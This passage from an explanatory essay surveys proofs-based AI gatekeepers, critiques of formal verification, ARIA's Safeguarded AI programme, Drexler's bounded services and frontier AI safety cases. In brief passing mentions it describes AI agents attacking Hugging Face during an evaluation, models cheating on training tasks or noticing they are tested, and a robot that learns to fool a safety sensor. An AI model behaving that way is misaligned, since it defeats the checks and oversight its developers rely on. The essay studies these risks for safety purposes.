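The result depends entirely on the world model. If the floor is wet and the robot slips 30% of the time, the risk is about $(3/7)^6$, or one in 160. A cautious engineer could use a similar certificate that covers every slip rate up to 30%. But to keep the risk below two in a million, the backup program would then have to take over when the robot is sixteen steps from the edge instead of six, which might stop the robot from using the landing at all. A model extracted from the robot's own choices wouldn't solve this. If the robot met the bounded-failure standard with a failure rate of 0.1 up to depth 101, an estimated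 slip rate of 10% would be compatible with a true rate of about 15%, which raises the risk to roughly one in 30,000.

### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover before it landed on Mars in 2021. They proved that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

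Dickson thinks that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. One proposal was a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. To know whether a new virus is harmful, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about $10^{18}$ times as much work, even if human cells were as simple and never affected one another. The simulation would also need starting data, and Google's map of just a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

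Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, makes the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares the modelling required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but thinks restricting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive.

A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the original proposals were narrower. Proving that a machine can't make certain listed pathogens requires a list and a way to compare sequences, but not a simulation of the body. This is right, though such a machine could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme that funds this research, replied that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. That answers one of Dickson's charges, but a probability calculated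 from a wrong model can be wrong by a factor of thousands, as in the wet floor example.

Human psychology is harder to model than a floor. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach as a way to handle systems that might become able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of psychology, meaning one that includes every way a person might react. If the model allows any reaction to anything the robot says, almost any sentence might persuade a child to light the hob, so the gatekeeper would have to keep the robot silent. Someone would have to justify leaving any reaction out of the model.

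Even the rule about the hob is difficult to specify. A sensor can't detect whether an adult is present, only whether, for example, there is something warm and more than 1.4 metres tall. One can prove that the valve stays shut unless the sensor gives that signal, but a tall ten-year-old would also trigger the sensor.

More general specifications have other problems. Ammann gives the example of limiting how much more likely an AI may make a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Under this limit, a robot isn't held responsible for dangers it didn't create, but it may also ignore a burning pan, since ignoring the pan is the same as doing nothing. Ammann's list of the programme's open problems includes how to choose acceptable risks and whose preferences should count.

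Dickson also asks how a customer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann accepts that this is a problem, especially when a regulator has to rely on a company's proof. Cryptography and secure hardware may help, but they would still need to be adapted.

### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. It began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

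In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

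The reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the politics, so none of this shows that a gatekeeper can't work. But the original idea remains undemonstrated. The new direction is also consistent with Dickson's view of where proofs are most useful today. In software, the world model can be the exact rules of a programming language. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems such as a helicopter.

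Ammann expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that people will have to spend most of their checking effort on specifications and assumptions. Dickson doubts that AI will help much with those until it is superhuman, which he thinks would be too late. Language models have since begun to write specifications as well as proofs, but only for software, so his claim about physics and biology remains untested.

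### Many bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. He describes how a large collection of AI services could together provide general intelligence. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, and some services develop new ones. The collection could eventually do any job, although no part of it has long-term goals of its own.

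This would make some proofs much easier. The household robot could have separate services for seeing, planning routes, cooking and controlling the hob. If only the hob service can open the gas valve, a proof about that small program covers the hob rule, whatever mistakes the other services make. Under the economic definition, such a collection might not count as an AGI, because OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy and Drexler expects people to direct the important services.

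Services that are safe individually can be unsafe together. One cleaning service might use bleach and another a product containing ammonia. Each is safe alone, but if both clean the same floor, they produce a toxic gas. Someone has to specify how services may interact, and new services keep creating new interactions.

Competition may be a greater difficulty. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Unlike a tool, an agent can decide what to look up, what to practise and when to act without waiting for a person. Drexler replies that people can automate nearly all useful work without giving one system open-ended control. That may be true, but companies now sell general agents that operate a customer's computer, so Drexler's structure won't arise just because it is possible.

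### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case doesn't require everything to be proved mathematically. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

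Different parts of a safety case can use different kinds of evidence. For the hob, a proof could show that the valve opens only when the sensor reports an adult, but the sensor itself would have to be tested. After 30,000 tests in empty kitchens without a false report, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that false reports occur less than once in 10,000 times. Suppose trials also show that the robot tries to light the hob in an empty kitchen about once in 1,000 days. If the two failures are independent, the combined risk is below one in ten million per day, though with a million robots in use that could still mean an accident every ten days.

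The weak point is the assumption of independence, which is reasonable for a worn part and a power cut but less so for a system that can notice a safeguard and look for a way round it. A robot that had learned that a coat on a warm radiator fools the sensor could get past it every time, and the risk would go back up to one in 1,000 days.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

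The safeguards in the guidelines are mainly tests, barriers, monitoring and human review. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to penalise models that cheat on their training tasks and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find weaknesses.

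A familiar objection to safety cases is that people who want to finish a project will look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. To address this problem, OpenAI's guidelines require a person from another team to look for flaws in each case and write a dissent, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Every senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run, and the company must be ready to pause all affected runs at once if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case. These measures are sensible, but the dissenters and the leaders all work for the company that wants the model.

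The guidelines cover training but not deployment, where a general system meets far more situations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's safeguards differ between the two. During training, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and relies heavily on containment, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It is fairly easy to specify that a computer must have no outside connection, and engineers can formally verify some of the software that enforces this. A deployed model needs outside access to work for customers, so OpenAI then has to depend more on alignment and on controls around the model. The safety argument therefore depends more on the model behaving well, which nobody can yet specify exactly.
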